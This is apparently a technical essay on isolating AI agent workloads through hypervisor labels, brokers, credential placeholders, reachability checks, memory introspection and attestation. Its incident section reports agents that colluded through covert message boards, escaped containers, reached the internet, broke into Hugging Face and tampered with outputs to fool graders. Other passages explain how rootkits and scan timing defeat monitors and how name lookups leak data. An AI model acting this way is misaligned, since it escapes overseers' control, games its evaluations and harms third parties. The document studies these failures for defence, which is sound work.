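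Virtual machines can also share parts of a computer outside the processor cores. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) found that when guests use the same stored files, timing can reveal which files the host holds in its page cache, even across virtual machines. It measured the signal but did not carry out a complete attack. Labels can help here, because sHype would not let two agents with no common type use the same disk image. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports that graphics processors that share a host's memory can also have a timing channel.

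### Leaks through a third guest

A rule that checks only which virtual machines are running now can miss a leak that takes two steps. In an example from Jaeger and colleagues, Oil-A and Oil-B conflict, so they may not run together, but Bank-C may run with either. Bank-C first shares a host with Oil-A and gets its data through a covert channel. Oil-A then stops, Oil-B starts, and Bank-C passes the data to Oil-B. This never breaks the rule, because Oil-A and Oil-B never run at the same time. Even stopping Bank-C before Oil-B starts might not help, because Bank-C could save the data to a disk that a later Bank-C guest reads.

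Jaeger and colleagues propose checking permitted connections and possible covert channels together. They assume that covert flows can run in both directions between any two guests that have shared a host. Information might therefore travel from one guest to another along a path of flows, each either permitted by the policy or covert. Before starting a guest, the system adds the covert flows that the new placement would create, and it refuses to start the guest if a path would then connect two guests that the policy says must stay apart.

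In the example cluster, this check would prevent Mirror from starting on the same host as Train, even if both agents ran on other hosts. Data could pass from Train to Mirror through a covert channel, then from Mirror to Agent-1 through a connection that the labels permit. The label rule and the conflict set {weights, agent} would both allow this placement.

The drawback is that restrictions accumulate. If A and B must stay apart and C has run next to A, then C may no longer run next to B. If C then runs next to D, D may not run next to B either. Eventually, there might be no computer on which a guest is allowed to run. The alternative is to divide the workloads into fixed groups in advance, which takes more planning but avoids unexpected restrictions.

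Conflict sets also apply in both directions, which is stricter than some operators would want. A developer might allow reviewed results from an agent to flow into training while forbidding any flow of weights to the agent. Jaeger and colleagues suggest giving each workload its own list of conflicts, so that a rule can forbid flow in only one direction. They compared these policies only in theory and left efficient enforcement, especially across several hosts, to future work.

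sHype already offers a simple version of fixed groups. Domain 0 normally has every type in its label, but an administrator can reduce its label on one host to {weights}. The hypervisor then refuses to run guests with any other sharing type on that host, which excludes both agents and Mirror. Anything that Train leaves in memory can reach only later guests that are also allowed to handle weights.

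### How many hosts the cluster needs

Store and Train have the placement type weights. The other guests' types depend on how finely the administrator wants to separate them:

| Conflict set | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Hosts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five guests | | | 1 |
| {weights, agent} | Store, Train | Agent-1, Agent-2, Mirror | | 2 |
| {weights, agent-1, agent-2} | Store, Train | Agent-1, Mirror | Agent-2 | 3 |

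With two hosts, Mirror has the type agent, because the agents can attack it and it should not share a host with the weights. With three hosts, it cannot have both agent-1 and agent-2, because those types conflict. The administrator can give it its own type, mirror, and add a conflict set {weights, mirror} to keep it off Host 1. Mirror then shares Host 2 with Agent-1, so Agent-1 might learn through a side channel which packages Agent-2 requests. Running a separate mirror next to each agent would prevent this without a fourth host.

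Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. Similarly, types in the same conflict set need separate hosts, so a cluster needs at least as many hosts as the largest number of types from any one set that must run at the same time. It may need more when sets overlap. For example, the sets {weights, agent-1}, {weights, agent-2} and {agent-1, agent-2} have two members each, but running all three types at once takes three hosts because every pair conflicts.

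In a larger cluster, the choice of conflict set greatly affects how many hosts are needed. Suppose the guests that handle weights need the capacity of *w* hosts, the agents need the capacity of *a* hosts, and all guests are small enough to pack without gaps. Without conflict sets, the cluster needs *w* + *a* hosts, rounded up. With the conflict set {weights, agent}, the operator rounds *w* and *a* up separately, which adds at most one host, whatever the cluster's size.

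Separating every evaluation from every other takes far more hosts. If 200 agents each use 5% of a host, they fit on ten hosts. If each agent has its own type in one conflict set that also includes the weights, the cluster needs at least 201 hosts, and the 200 that run agents are each 95% idle. I expect the coarse rule to be worth the extra hosts for most developers, while the fine one makes sense only for evaluations that must not leak secrets to each other.

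Agents can also take turns, since the rule applies only to running guests. *Integrated Security Architecture for Virtual Machines* (Varadharajan and Tupakula, 2013) describes two hosts, each running a guest for a different bank, when a third, rival bank asks for space. The operator must buy another server or make the third bank wait until one of the other guests stops. An oil company's guest could still start right away because it does not conflict with the banks.

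### Scheduling and moving guests

A cluster usually has a scheduler, a program that chooses a host for each new guest. Suppose it has two empty hosts and the conflict set {weights, agent}. To balance the load, it starts Agent-1 on one host and Agent-2 on the other. Neither host can then run Train, although two hosts would have been enough if the agents had shared one. Brewer and Nash noticed the same problem with people. If every analyst has chosen to work on Oil-A, nobody may read Oil-B's files.

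The scheduler can avoid this because it has information about all the hosts. A hypervisor has information only about the guests on its own host, so it can refuse a bad placement but cannot find a better one. The host's check is still worth having alongside the scheduler's, because the scheduler may have a bug or be controlled by an attacker. Labels should come from a system separate from the scheduler. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the scheduler can label an agent as something harmless, and the host's check will pass. Xen no longer includes sHype, so operators who want a check on each host have to build it into the software that starts guests there.

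Migration, which moves a running guest to another host, can free a blocked cluster. If the scheduler moves Agent-2 to Agent-1's host, Agent-2's old host is empty and can take Train. The destination must apply the admission test to each arriving guest, or migration can bypass the rule. Varadharajan and Tupakula also require the source host to check that the destination is suitable before the guest leaves. This check is important for Train because migration sends its memory, including the weights, over the network to a machine whose hypervisor then has full access to the weights.

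Conflict sets also make repairs and failures harder to handle. In the three-host layout, no host can take over another's guests, because each runs a conflicting type, but one empty spare could replace any of the three. To keep running after losing a host, an operator therefore needs two hosts if there are no conflict sets, three with {weights, agent}, and four with {weights, agent-1, agent-2}.

Spreading guests across hosts also means the hypervisor can't check some of their connections. Event channels and grants work only within one host, so when Agent-2 runs on Host 3, its permitted connection to Mirror on Host 2 must cross the network. Sailer and colleagues proposed a trusted guest on each host to carry this traffic. These guests would first check each other's software, then connect their virtual networks through an encrypted tunnel and apply the same labels at both ends. They would join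 the trusted computing base, so a connection between hosts would depend on more trusted code than a connection within one host.

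## Controlled communication and the problem of shared services

Labels and placement rules control which guests may connect and where they may run, but not what they send. To allow a package request but block the transfer of a stolen file, an operator needs a *broker*, a trusted program outside the guest that checks each request against a policy, logs it and carries it out only if the policy allows it. This works only if the guest cannot bypass the broker.

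### How data leaves a guest

Most guests reach disks and networks through virtio, a standard for virtual devices. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe the two halves of each device. The frontend is a driver in the guest's kernel, and the backend is a program that usually runs on the host. They share some memory, which holds buffers of data and queues of *descriptors*. A descriptor gives a buffer's address and length, and states whether the backend should read it or write to it. A request takes four steps:

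1. The driver writes the request into a buffer.
2. It adds a descriptor for that buffer to the queue and signals the backend.
3. The backend finds the buffer, does the work and writes any response into a second buffer that the driver supplied.
4. The backend signals the driver, which processes the response and reuses the buffers.

The driver queues empty buffers in advance so that the backend can fill them with data the driver did not request, such as an incoming network packet.

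The backend is a good place to enforce rules because everything the guest sends passes through it, but it is also exposed to attack. An agent that controls its guest's kernel can write any address into a descriptor or change a buffer while the backend is reading it, so the backend has to check every address and copy each request before checking it against the rules.

How much the backend can inspect depends on the device. A virtual network card delivers packets with visible addresses and port numbers, but their contents are usually encrypted. A *vsock*, or virtual socket, delivers a stream of bytes from a program in the guest to a program on the host, without internet addresses or routing. If a guest has a vsock and no network card, its data goes further only if the host program forwards it.

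### One network request

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source system built this way. The system runs each agent job in its own Firecracker microVM, a virtual machine with few emulated devices, and with no network card. The guest has three vsock ports. The host sends commands through one, the guest makes outbound connections through another, and the third delivers the guest's settings once at start-up and then closes.

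Suppose Agent-1 runs in such a box and installs a package from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, which the operator has put on the list of allowed hosts. The installer passes its request to a small forwarding program in the guest, which sends it over the vsock to a proxy on the host. The proxy is the broker for network traffic, and it works in this order:

1. It finds PyPI's name on the list.
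2. It looks up the name's internet address itself and refuses private addresses, the host's own addresses and the special addresses from which cloud machines can fetch their own credentials.
3. It asks the *signer*, a separate process that the guest cannot reach, for a decision. The signer applies its own policy and adds a signed entry to the log.
4. It connects to the address it checked. It does not look up the name again, because an attacker who controls a name could point it somewhere else between the check and the connection.
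5. It checks that the opening message of the encrypted connection names the same host, then starts forwarding data.

This is *default-deny* networking, in which the broker refuses any destination that the policy does not list. A list of forbidden destinations fails as soon as an agent finds one that nobody thought to include. Tracekit Box relaxes the default-deny rule slightly by letting a connection to an unlisted host wait up to two minutes for a person to approve it, if the signer agrees. An operator can also set the proxy to refuse such connections immediately.

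For an unlisted host, the proxy waits for both approvals before it looks up the name. The lookup can leak data, because an agent can encode a secret in a name such as *secret.example.com* and the owner of example.com will receive the query. Ghosh cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through name lookups that its network filter did not cover. A guest in Tracekit Box cannot make such lookups.

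If the signer stops responding, the proxy refuses every new connection. If the system loses a required record, it stops the box. The log covers only what crosses the boundary, so a script that runs a hundred commands inside the guest may leave a single entry.

Operators can also test a default-deny policy before they rely on it. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in restricted environments, limits them to 205 internet domains and probes each sandbox before the agent starts. Some probes try forbidden operations directly, some try to get around the blocks, and others check that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the evaluators discard the sandbox and start a new one.

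### Credentials the guest never holds

Agents often need passwords or access keys, for example to call a model or open a pull request on GitHub. An agent that can read a key can also send it to someone else. Tracekit Box and NVIDIA's OpenShell therefore keep the real key outside the agent's reach and give the agent a *placeholder*, a meaningless string that the broker replaces with the key in outgoing requests.

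In Ghosh's system, the operator ties each key to exact host names and to one header, a labelled field at the start of a web request. When Agent-1 sends its placeholder to GitHub in the right header, the proxy inserts the real key. If the agent puts the placeholder anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. The proxy also removes the real key from responses, in case the server repeats it. On an encrypted connection to a host with no key tied to it, the proxy can read only the host's name and port, so a placeholder could get through, but it would be useless to the recipient.

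NVIDIA's *Providers* describes two separate checks in OpenShell. The network policy must allow the request, and the key must be tied to the destination. If a policy allows uploads to another site, a placeholder for a GitHub key still fails there because the key is not tied to that site. The proxy can replace placeholders in headers and web addresses, and in request bodies if the operator enables that. It does not replace them in cookies or in traffic it cannot read as ordinary web requests.

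Placeholders prevent an agent from stealing a key but not from misusing it. An agent that may use a GitHub key can still do anything on GitHub that the key allows, so the key should have few rights. The code that swaps the strings also has to be correct. When Ghosh's team fed malformed input to the parts of Tracekit Box that read untrusted data, it found nine flaws. The team fixed all of them, including the most serious, which could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the log recorded the right one.

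### One file write

When Agent-1 edits a source file, the guest's kernel turns the edit into writes to blocks of a virtual disk, and the driver queues them for the backend, which stores them in a disk image on the host. Tracekit Box does not check these writes, and does not need to, because the disk belongs to this guest alone. This disk starts empty and receives the guest's changes. A separate read-only disk holds a copy of the operator's code, without the project's version history or known types of credential file.

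The check comes when the work leaves the guest. When the box stops, software in the guest turns the changes into a patch, a text file that lists them file by file. The host treats the patch as hostile input because the agent may have tampered with it. When the operator applies the patch, Tracekit Box:

- parses it strictly and confirms that Git, the standard version-control program, reads it the same way
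- refuses certain sensitive files unless the operator explicitly allows them
- asks the signer to decide on each file
- checks that the operator's copy has not changed in the meantime, then writes the files itself.

The sensitive files include instructions that a build server runs automatically. An agent that could edit them might get its own code to run outside the sandbox, with access to the project's real keys. If a write fails partway through, the system lists the files it has already written but does not restore them.

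This kind of write-back suits source code, which a person can read before accepting. The signer's rules can flag a suspicious path, but they cannot establish whether a plausible change to a scoring function is legitimate. Checkpoints from Train would be harder to handle this way, because nobody can review billions of numbers and Tracekit Box limits a patch to 64 MiB by default. A broker between Train and Store could check a checkpoint's size, format and destination, and refuse to overwrite older ones, but it could not determine what the model has learned.

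Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed in an automated test in October 2026. The test took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the system image and starting the guest. Each check is scripted and covers one case, such as whether the guest has no network card or whether the proxy blocks a placeholder in the wrong header. Ghosh has not yet tested the system against a capable agent trying to get out, or measured how much delay the proxy and signer add.

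Detailed checks also need more trusted code. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines, roughly ten times the Xen version of sHype, and much of it reads data that an attacker controls. Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the whole monitor is much harder to meet for a broker than for a table of labels.

### OpenShell and the order of the layers

OpenShell, the network filter in the July 2026 Red Hat test, controls each request more finely. NVIDIA describes three main parts: a command-line tool, a *gateway* that holds policies and keys, and a *supervisor* that starts the agent and enforces the rules. The supervisor sends outbound traffic through a proxy, which can check the destination, the program making the request, and the method and path of a web request. A policy might let an agent read from a site but not post to it. Operators can change network rules while the agent runs,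 but they have to recreate the sandbox to change its rules on files and processes.

OpenShell does not analyze the meaning of what an agent sends. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) presents a similar sandbox that adds machine-learning classifiers to examine message content. These may catch a secret in an otherwise permitted request, but they can also miss one.

In the test, Red Hat allowed each OpenShell-protected agent to contact only its model server. The testers ran the leaking command themselves rather than using hostile text to trick the model into running it. To check for an escape, they started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine and read a marker file. Only the configuration with both layers stopped both attacks. Red Hat did not measure how much the two layers slow an agent.

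The combined configuration ran OpenShell inside the virtual machine, and the test covered the two attacks separately. An attacker could combine them by using a kernel flaw to take over the guest, then switch off the filter and send the data out. Red Hat acknowledges that OpenShell's proxy and supervisor share a kernel with the agent, so a kernel attack could corrupt them. The virtual machine would still protect the host, but with the filter off, nothing would prevent the data from leaving.

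Tracekit Box avoids this problem by running its proxy on the host. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a newer OpenShell layout that runs the supervisor and the agent in separate environments, such as two containers. In this layout, an outer barrier blocks every network path from the agent except the one to its supervisor. The split protects against a kernel flaw only if a virtual machine separates the agent from the supervisor. Airlock puts the supervisor in a second virtual machine that even the host cannot read.

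### When permitted connections add up

Even a perfect broker controls only where an agent's data goes first. Ghosh points out that Tracekit Box restricts which hosts an agent may contact but not what it sends them, and that some hosts forward data. For example, the public package proxy for the Go programming language fetches packages from whatever site a request names. An agent allowed to use the proxy can encode data in a request that names a site of its choosing, and the proxy will deliver the data there.

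The example cluster has the same weakness. Agent-1 can leave a file on Mirror for Agent-2 to read, even though the labels forbid the two agents from communicating.

The operator can find such paths by treating the permitted flows as a directed graph. Each guest is a point, and an arrow from *a* to *b* means that the policy lets information pass directly from *a* to *b*. Guest *b* is *reachable* from *a* if a chain of arrows leads from *a* to *b*. The operator also lists the ordered pairs of guests that must stay separate. The policy passes if *b* is unreachable from *a* for every listed pair (*a*, *b*).

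The five guests form 20 ordered pairs. Simple type enforcement permits flow in both directions for three pairs of guests, which gives six arrows, and it denies the other 14 ordered pairs. Following the arrows from each guest shows that two of those 14 are connected anyway:

| Starting guest | Reachable in one step | Reachable in any number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Train | Train |
| Train | Store | Store |
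| Agent-1 | Mirror | Mirror, Agent-2 |
| Agent-2 | Mirror | Mirror, Agent-1 |
| Mirror | Agent-1, Agent-2 | Agent-1, Agent-2 |

If Mirror downloads its packages from the internet, the graph also needs a point for the internet, with arrows to and from Mirror, because a download starts with an outgoing request. Both agents can then reach the internet through Mirror, although neither has permission to connect to it directly.

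The test would also have caught the labelling mistake described earlier, in which an administrator adds the type weights to Mirror's label and so creates a path from Store through Mirror to the internet.

The data a service retains matters as much as its connections. If Mirror keeps Agent-1's file for a week, an agent that starts after Agent-1 has stopped can still read it. The graph must therefore include earlier guests whose data survives, just as the placement check by Jaeger and colleagues had to keep a record of which guests had shared a host.

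Some systems make this test part of setting up a connection. Abdollahi and colleagues describe MICA, an extension of the firmware that manages protected virtual machines on Arm processors. Each guest supplies a policy that can restrict which partners it connects to directly and which guests or hosts those partners can reach. The firmware checks the policies against the guests' actual memory mappings and opens the channels only if the two match.

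Reachability is a pessimistic test because it assumes that every guest forwards everything it receives. Agents usually call the same model server, so the test reports a path between them even if that server keeps no data between requests. An operator who trusts a service to keep its clients' data separate can represent it as several points, one per client, with no arrows between them. The graph then passes the test, but the isolation it shows depends on the service's software.

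### OpenAI's shared package service

In 2026, agents at OpenAI used such a path. OpenAI ran training and evaluation jobs in separate containers and gave many of them no direct internet access. To let agents install software, it ran an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. Many jobs shared this service and used the same credential for it.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first wrote a file to the service on April 20. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file it needed for its task left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to reply. The shared credential gave them enough access to do this without exploiting a software flaw. By May 26, some agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

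On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the evaluation and the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI then found the intrusion, rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the flawed functions. Incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

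On July 8, agents reached the internet again and started a new message board, this time by writing messages in the names of directories. The next day, two agents took control of the virtual machine around their container. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of them from connecting to the internet, but it then got out through further weaknesses in the package service. From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face using credentials they had found online and flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to the break-in on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

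METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied the week of the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that no important information is missing except where the report notes it.

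The agents were trying to pass their tests. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked for the whole evaluation. They wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to fool it, and some tampered with their own outputs. Impossible tasks made this behavior worse. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

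On July 20, OpenAI required microVMs for all jobs in this environment, initially blocked all their outbound connections and cut off access to the package service, which it later removed entirely. It then began longer-term changes:

- Outbound connections may go only to a short list of approved destinations, and the restrictions also cover indirect routes through shared services and private network links.
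- High-risk jobs may not reach the internet directly or through another system. They may use only a service that supplies cached internet content, and only for specific tasks.
- Untrusted model code must run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent one across the cluster.
- Neither a job nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.
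- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that jobs can still reach, and is using its own models to test these barriers regularly.

### What label rules would have stopped

Applying the label rules to the incident shows how little pairwise checks would have done on their own:

| Step | Rules for each pair of guests | Reachability test before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave messages for each other in the package service | Permit it, because every agent may use the service | Reports a path between the agents |
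| Agents reach the internet through the service | Permit it, because the service may download packages | Reports a path to the internet |
| Agents exploit flaws to take over the service | Do not prevent it | Does not find the flaws, but shows what a hijacked service could reach |
| Agents move from the service to other internal systems | Could block it if the service had its own virtual machine and a narrow label | Reports any path that remains |
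| Agents use stolen credentials at Hugging Face | Do not apply outside the cluster | Does not apply, but fixing the path to the internet removes this route |

On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents moved to other internal systems. They escaped one of the package service's containers, took over the host machine and spread through the connected cluster. If the service had run in its own virtual machine, exploiting a kernel flaw would have given them only that virtual machine and its permitted connections.

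The results also depend on how finely the operator assigns types. The evaluation ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and OpenAI meant to isolate each one. If all the agents had shared one type, the rules would have let them communicate directly, and the test would have found no forbidden pairs. Enforcing the intended isolation would have required a separate type for each agent.

Labels would not have fixed the shared credential either. A separate credential for each run would have made the notes easier to trace and revoke. But when OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs in July, agents built a larger message board within days. The credential made the first board easy to build, but the underlying problem was a service that stored records of one agent's actions where another agent could read them.

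### Three ways to repair a shared service

One solution is to give each label its own mirror. In the example cluster, Mirror-1 would have the label {eval-1} and Mirror-2 the label {eval-2}. The graph then has no path within the cluster between the agents, and the hypervisor enforces this without relying on the mirrors' software. If both mirrors download from the same upstream cache, though, they can recreate the path, because one agent's request may change what the other finds there. The number of mirrors also grows with the number of labels, so while two evaluations need only one extra guest, tens of thousands of isolated agents would need tens of thousands of mirrors.

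Read-only access to Mirror may be easier to provide, but the incident shows that it is not enough to stop agents from leaving messages. METR found that agents created their directories with only the permissions needed to install packages. They had first noticed one another because the service's cache showed what other agents had downloaded. A download request sends information to the service, and it becomes a message if the service records it where other agents can see it.

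Access is truly read-only only if no information flows from the agent to the service. An operator can achieve this by having a separate guest download the packages, saving them to a disk image and attaching a copy to each agent. The backend refuses all writes to that disk, and the agent reads the packages directly instead of sending requests to a shared service. Under sHype, each agent needs its own copy with its own type, because a common type that let both agents use the same disk would also let them communicate directly. Separate copies take more storage, but they also avoid the timing leaks that can occur when guests share files.

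The drawback is that somebody has to choose the packages in advance. At OpenAI, the first note on the message board was a request for a missing file, so an incomplete disk image may give an agent a reason to look for another way to get what it needs. Operators should let agents report a missing package and give up on the task without a penalty.

The last option is to keep one Mirror and rely on its software to separate the two evaluations in its files, cache, logs, error messages and directory names. As METR understands it, Artifactory was not explicitly designed to isolate its users' activity. OpenAI's agents also found several previously unknown flaws in it, so it would have been a poor choice even with better settings. A smaller service that looks up a name and returns a file, with no downloads, plug-ins or stored requests, would be far easier to verify.

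| Remedy | What must work correctly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One mirror per label | Hypervisor, labels and separate sources for the mirrors | One more guest for each label |
| Packages on a read-only disk | Hypervisor and disk backend | Choosing packages in advance and storing copies |
| One trusted mirror | All of the above, plus the mirror's own software | Writing and verifying that software |

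For agents that must stay isolated from each other, the read-only disk is the best default. It removes the paths between agents and to the internet, and it adds almost no trusted code. Separate mirrors make sense for a few long evaluations whose package needs are hard to predict. A guest should push approved packages to the mirrors so that agents' requests never travel upstream. A shared service is harder to avoid when agents need live answers, as they do from a model server. The operator then has to rely on the service's code to keep the agents isolated from each other.

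## When a guest's report about itself can be trusted

Access control is enforced beneath the guest because an attacker may control everything inside it, including its kernel. A compromised kernel can leave a process out of the list of running programs, show a virus scanner a clean copy of an infected file, or pass every health check. Ghosh cites this risk as the reason Tracekit Box keeps its checks on the host.

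The host can make many decisions without a report from the guest. The second-level page tables determine which memory the guest can reach, and the guest cannot write to them. The host also has its own record of the devices it attached, the guest's label and the other guests running beside it. A broker on the host can log the destination, time and volume of the guest's traffic.

The guest's kernel creates processes and files, which to the hypervisor are only bytes in memory and blocks on a disk. An operator who wants to know which program sent a request, what a file means or why an agent called a tool normally has to rely on something inside the guest. For instance, OpenShell can allow only certain programs to contact a site. An agent that takes over the guest's kernel can make its request look like one from a permitted program, although a proxy outside the guest would still enforce the list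 of destinations. Rules that protect model weights should therefore depend on labels, devices and destinations, not program names.

### Reading a guest's memory from outside

*Virtual machine introspection*, a technique that dates from 2003, tries to find out what is happening in a guest without relying on the guest's own reports. A monitor outside the guest reads its memory and its registers, which hold the values the processor is currently using. The main difficulty is that security rules are about processes and files, while the monitor reads only raw bytes. Researchers call this the *semantic gap*.

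Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealmEye*, present a monitor for Linux guests on Arm processors. It runs in the firmware that manages protected virtual machines, and lists a guest's processes in four steps:

1. It starts the scan when the guest has stopped running, and lets the guest resume only when the scan is over, so the memory does not change in between.
2. It reads two addresses from the guest's saved registers. One leads to the kernel's page table and the other to the kernel's record of the current process.
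3. The address of the process record, *v*, is virtual, so the monitor has to do in software what the processor does in hardware. It applies the guest's table *g*, then the second-level table *h*, and reads the bytes at *h*(*g*(*v*)).
4. It takes the process's name and number from known positions in the record, follows a pointer to the next record, and continues until it is back at the start.

The positions in the last step are correct only for one build of the kernel. Jain, Baig and colleagues point out in *SoK*, a 2014 survey of the field, that a new version of Linux appears every two or three months and that any new version may rearrange these records. Experts could not update their tools by hand that often, so most research moved to tools that work out the layout from the kernel's source code or by observing a clean copy. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and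 Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) tries machine learning instead, first on memory from a remote-login program and then on the memory of whole guests.

Qu and colleagues tested their monitor, RealmEye, on Diamorphine, a rootkit (malicious code that hides itself and other programs from the system's users). Linux tools find processes by listing a special directory, and Diamorphine replaces the kernel function that lists directories with one that skips chosen entries. When the researchers hid a process this way, the guest's own tools no longer showed it, but RealmEye found it because the kernel's record of the process was still in memory. On a clean guest, RealmEye's process list matched the guest's exactly.

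RealmEye also checked the system call table, where the kernel keeps the addresses of the functions that handle programs' requests. It flagged both entries that Diamorphine had redirected and raised no false alarms. The test covered only one rootkit, which uses exactly the two techniques that RealmEye looks for.

The speed of these checks is harder to judge because no commercial processor had the necessary Arm features, so the researchers used a simulator. Listing 50 processes took about 1.2 million cycles. Checking the system call table took 192 million because Linux places the table at a random address and the monitor has to search for it. The simulator does not model caches, so these figures are useful for comparing the two checks but do not predict the delay on a real machine.

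### How a hostile kernel can mislead the monitor

Diamorphine is an easy case because it changes what programs in the guest see but leaves the kernel's records alone. Other rootkits alter the records. Jain and colleagues explain that Linux tracks processes in a linked list for finding them and a tree for scheduling them. A rootkit can remove a process from the list but leave it in the tree, so the process keeps running. RealmEye follows the list and would miss the process.

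A monitor can detect a hidden process by comparing the guest kernel's process list with its run queue, which holds the processes waiting to run. Google Cloud's VM Threat Detection scans guests from the hypervisor and reports any process that is in the run queue but missing from the list. An attacker might then run the malicious code as an extra thread inside a legitimate process, so that both structures look normal.

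Some researchers have looked for properties of kernel records that a rootkit cannot change to disguise its own record without crashing the system. They altered the records' fields one at a time and noted which changes crashed the kernel. A monitor that searches memory for those properties will find every record that the kernel could use, but it will also raise some false alarms.

This defence fails if the attacker also changes the kernel's code. Suppose the new code swaps two fields in every process record. The kernel works as before, but a monitor that relies on the old layout reads the wrong values, which the attacker can choose. Jain and colleagues therefore distinguish the *weak* semantic gap, the engineering task of interpreting an honest kernel's memory, from the *strong* semantic gap, the task of interpreting memory that a hostile kernel has arranged to deceive the monitor. They considered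 the weak gap solved but knew of no solution to the strong one.

RealmEye does not close the strong gap either. It takes the layout of process records from the original kernel file. It locates the system call table by starting from a register that Qu and colleagues describe as impossible to forge from inside the guest. But an Arm kernel sets that register at boot, so an attacker who controls the kernel should be able to point it elsewhere.

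### Scans that come too late

The hypervisor can block some tampering as it happens. If it marks the page holding the system call table as read-only in the second-level page table, any attempt to write there suspends the guest. This works for data that should never change, but Linux keeps many other sensitive pointers on the same pages as data that changes constantly, and stopping the guest at every write would be too slow. Most monitors therefore scan memory at intervals and find an attack only after it has happened.

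Short attacks can fall between two scans. If scans run every *T* seconds and a malicious process starts at a random moment and runs for *d* seconds, the chance that a scan catches it running is about *d*/*T* when *d* is less than *T*. One system in the 2014 survey needs 50 milliseconds per scan, so scanning every five seconds takes up 1% of the machine's time and misses a one-second process four times out of five. Google Cloud scans each guest when it is created and then every 30 minutes, which would miss a one-minute process 29 times out of 30. That interval suits the service's main targets, cryptocurrency miners and rootkits, because they have to stay in place to be useful, but an agent can copy a password in moments.

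These odds also hold only if the attacker cannot predict the scans. Reading a guest's memory disturbs its caches, and pausing a guest leaves a gap in its clock. Jain and colleagues warn that a rootkit could learn the schedule from these signs, repair the kernel's records just before each scan and break them again afterwards. Scanning at irregular intervals makes this harder.

Even after a scan detects a possible rootkit, the operator may end up relying on the guest's own report. Google Cloud's *Inspect a VM for signs of kernel memory tampering* recommends confirming the finding by running a series of Linux commands on the affected machine. A hidden module in the output confirms the finding, but a clean result is only weak evidence against a rootkit because the suspect kernel produced the output.

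### Reports that the host can check

A report from an untrusted guest is still useful if the host can check it against something the guest does not control. Ghosh plans to add a sensor inside each guest and compare its records with those of the host's proxy. If the proxy has logged a connection from Agent-1's guest to GitHub but the sensor has no record of any program using the network, something in the guest has hidden a program or disabled the sensor. A match is weaker evidence, since an attacker who knows what the proxy will log can forge sensor records to match.

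Jain and colleagues describe a research system, InkTag, that goes further by requiring the guest's kernel to prove that it carried out an application's request correctly. When an application asks the kernel to load a file into memory, it also reports the request directly to the hypervisor. The kernel must then tell the hypervisor which page-table change carries out that request. The hypervisor checks that the change affects the right part of memory and that the contents match a stored fingerprint of the file. The method works only if the hypervisor can trust the application to report its requests accurately, and in Agent-1's guest the application is the agent.

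Software in a protected part of the guest is a weaker solution. *Virtualization Security Combining Mandatory Access Control and Virtual Machine Introspection* (Win, Tianfield and Mair, 2014) proposes combining access rules at the hypervisor with a monitor in each guest's kernel, and using SELinux to protect the monitor from malware. But both the monitor and SELinux would depend on the kernel that the monitor is supposed to watch. The proposal includes a test plan but no results.

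### Attestation: checking how a guest started

Attestation is the strongest way to check a guest's report about itself, but it covers only some facts, mainly which software the guest started with. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or block of memory, and it changes if the contents change.

In a *measured boot*, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it. The hashes go into a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If the register holds *r* and the new measurement is *m*, the hardware replaces *r* with

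*H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. A malicious program that starts late in the sequence can add measurements, but it cannot remove the one that an earlier stage made of it.

The first measurement has to come from hardware, because software cannot reliably detect what is running beneath it. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) mentions two rootkits from 2006, SubVirt and Blue Pill, that used a hypervisor to hide from the operating system above. Perez and colleagues describe a special instruction on AMD processors that puts the processor into a known state and stops devices from writing to the memory that holds a small loader. The processor then sends the loader's hash to a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, which stores it in a register that only this instruction can set. The loader can then measure the rest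 of the system.

Newer processors can attest individual guests. Suppose that Store holds a decryption key and should release it to Train only if Train is running approved software. On an Arm system, the exchange could go like this:

1. The firmware hashes Train's initial contents, including its kernel and start-up options, before any of that code runs.
2. Store sends Train a random number that it has never used before, and Train passes it to the firmware.
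3. The firmware returns a token that contains the measurements and the random number. It carries a signature made with a key that Train cannot read.
4. Store checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. If everything matches, it releases the key.

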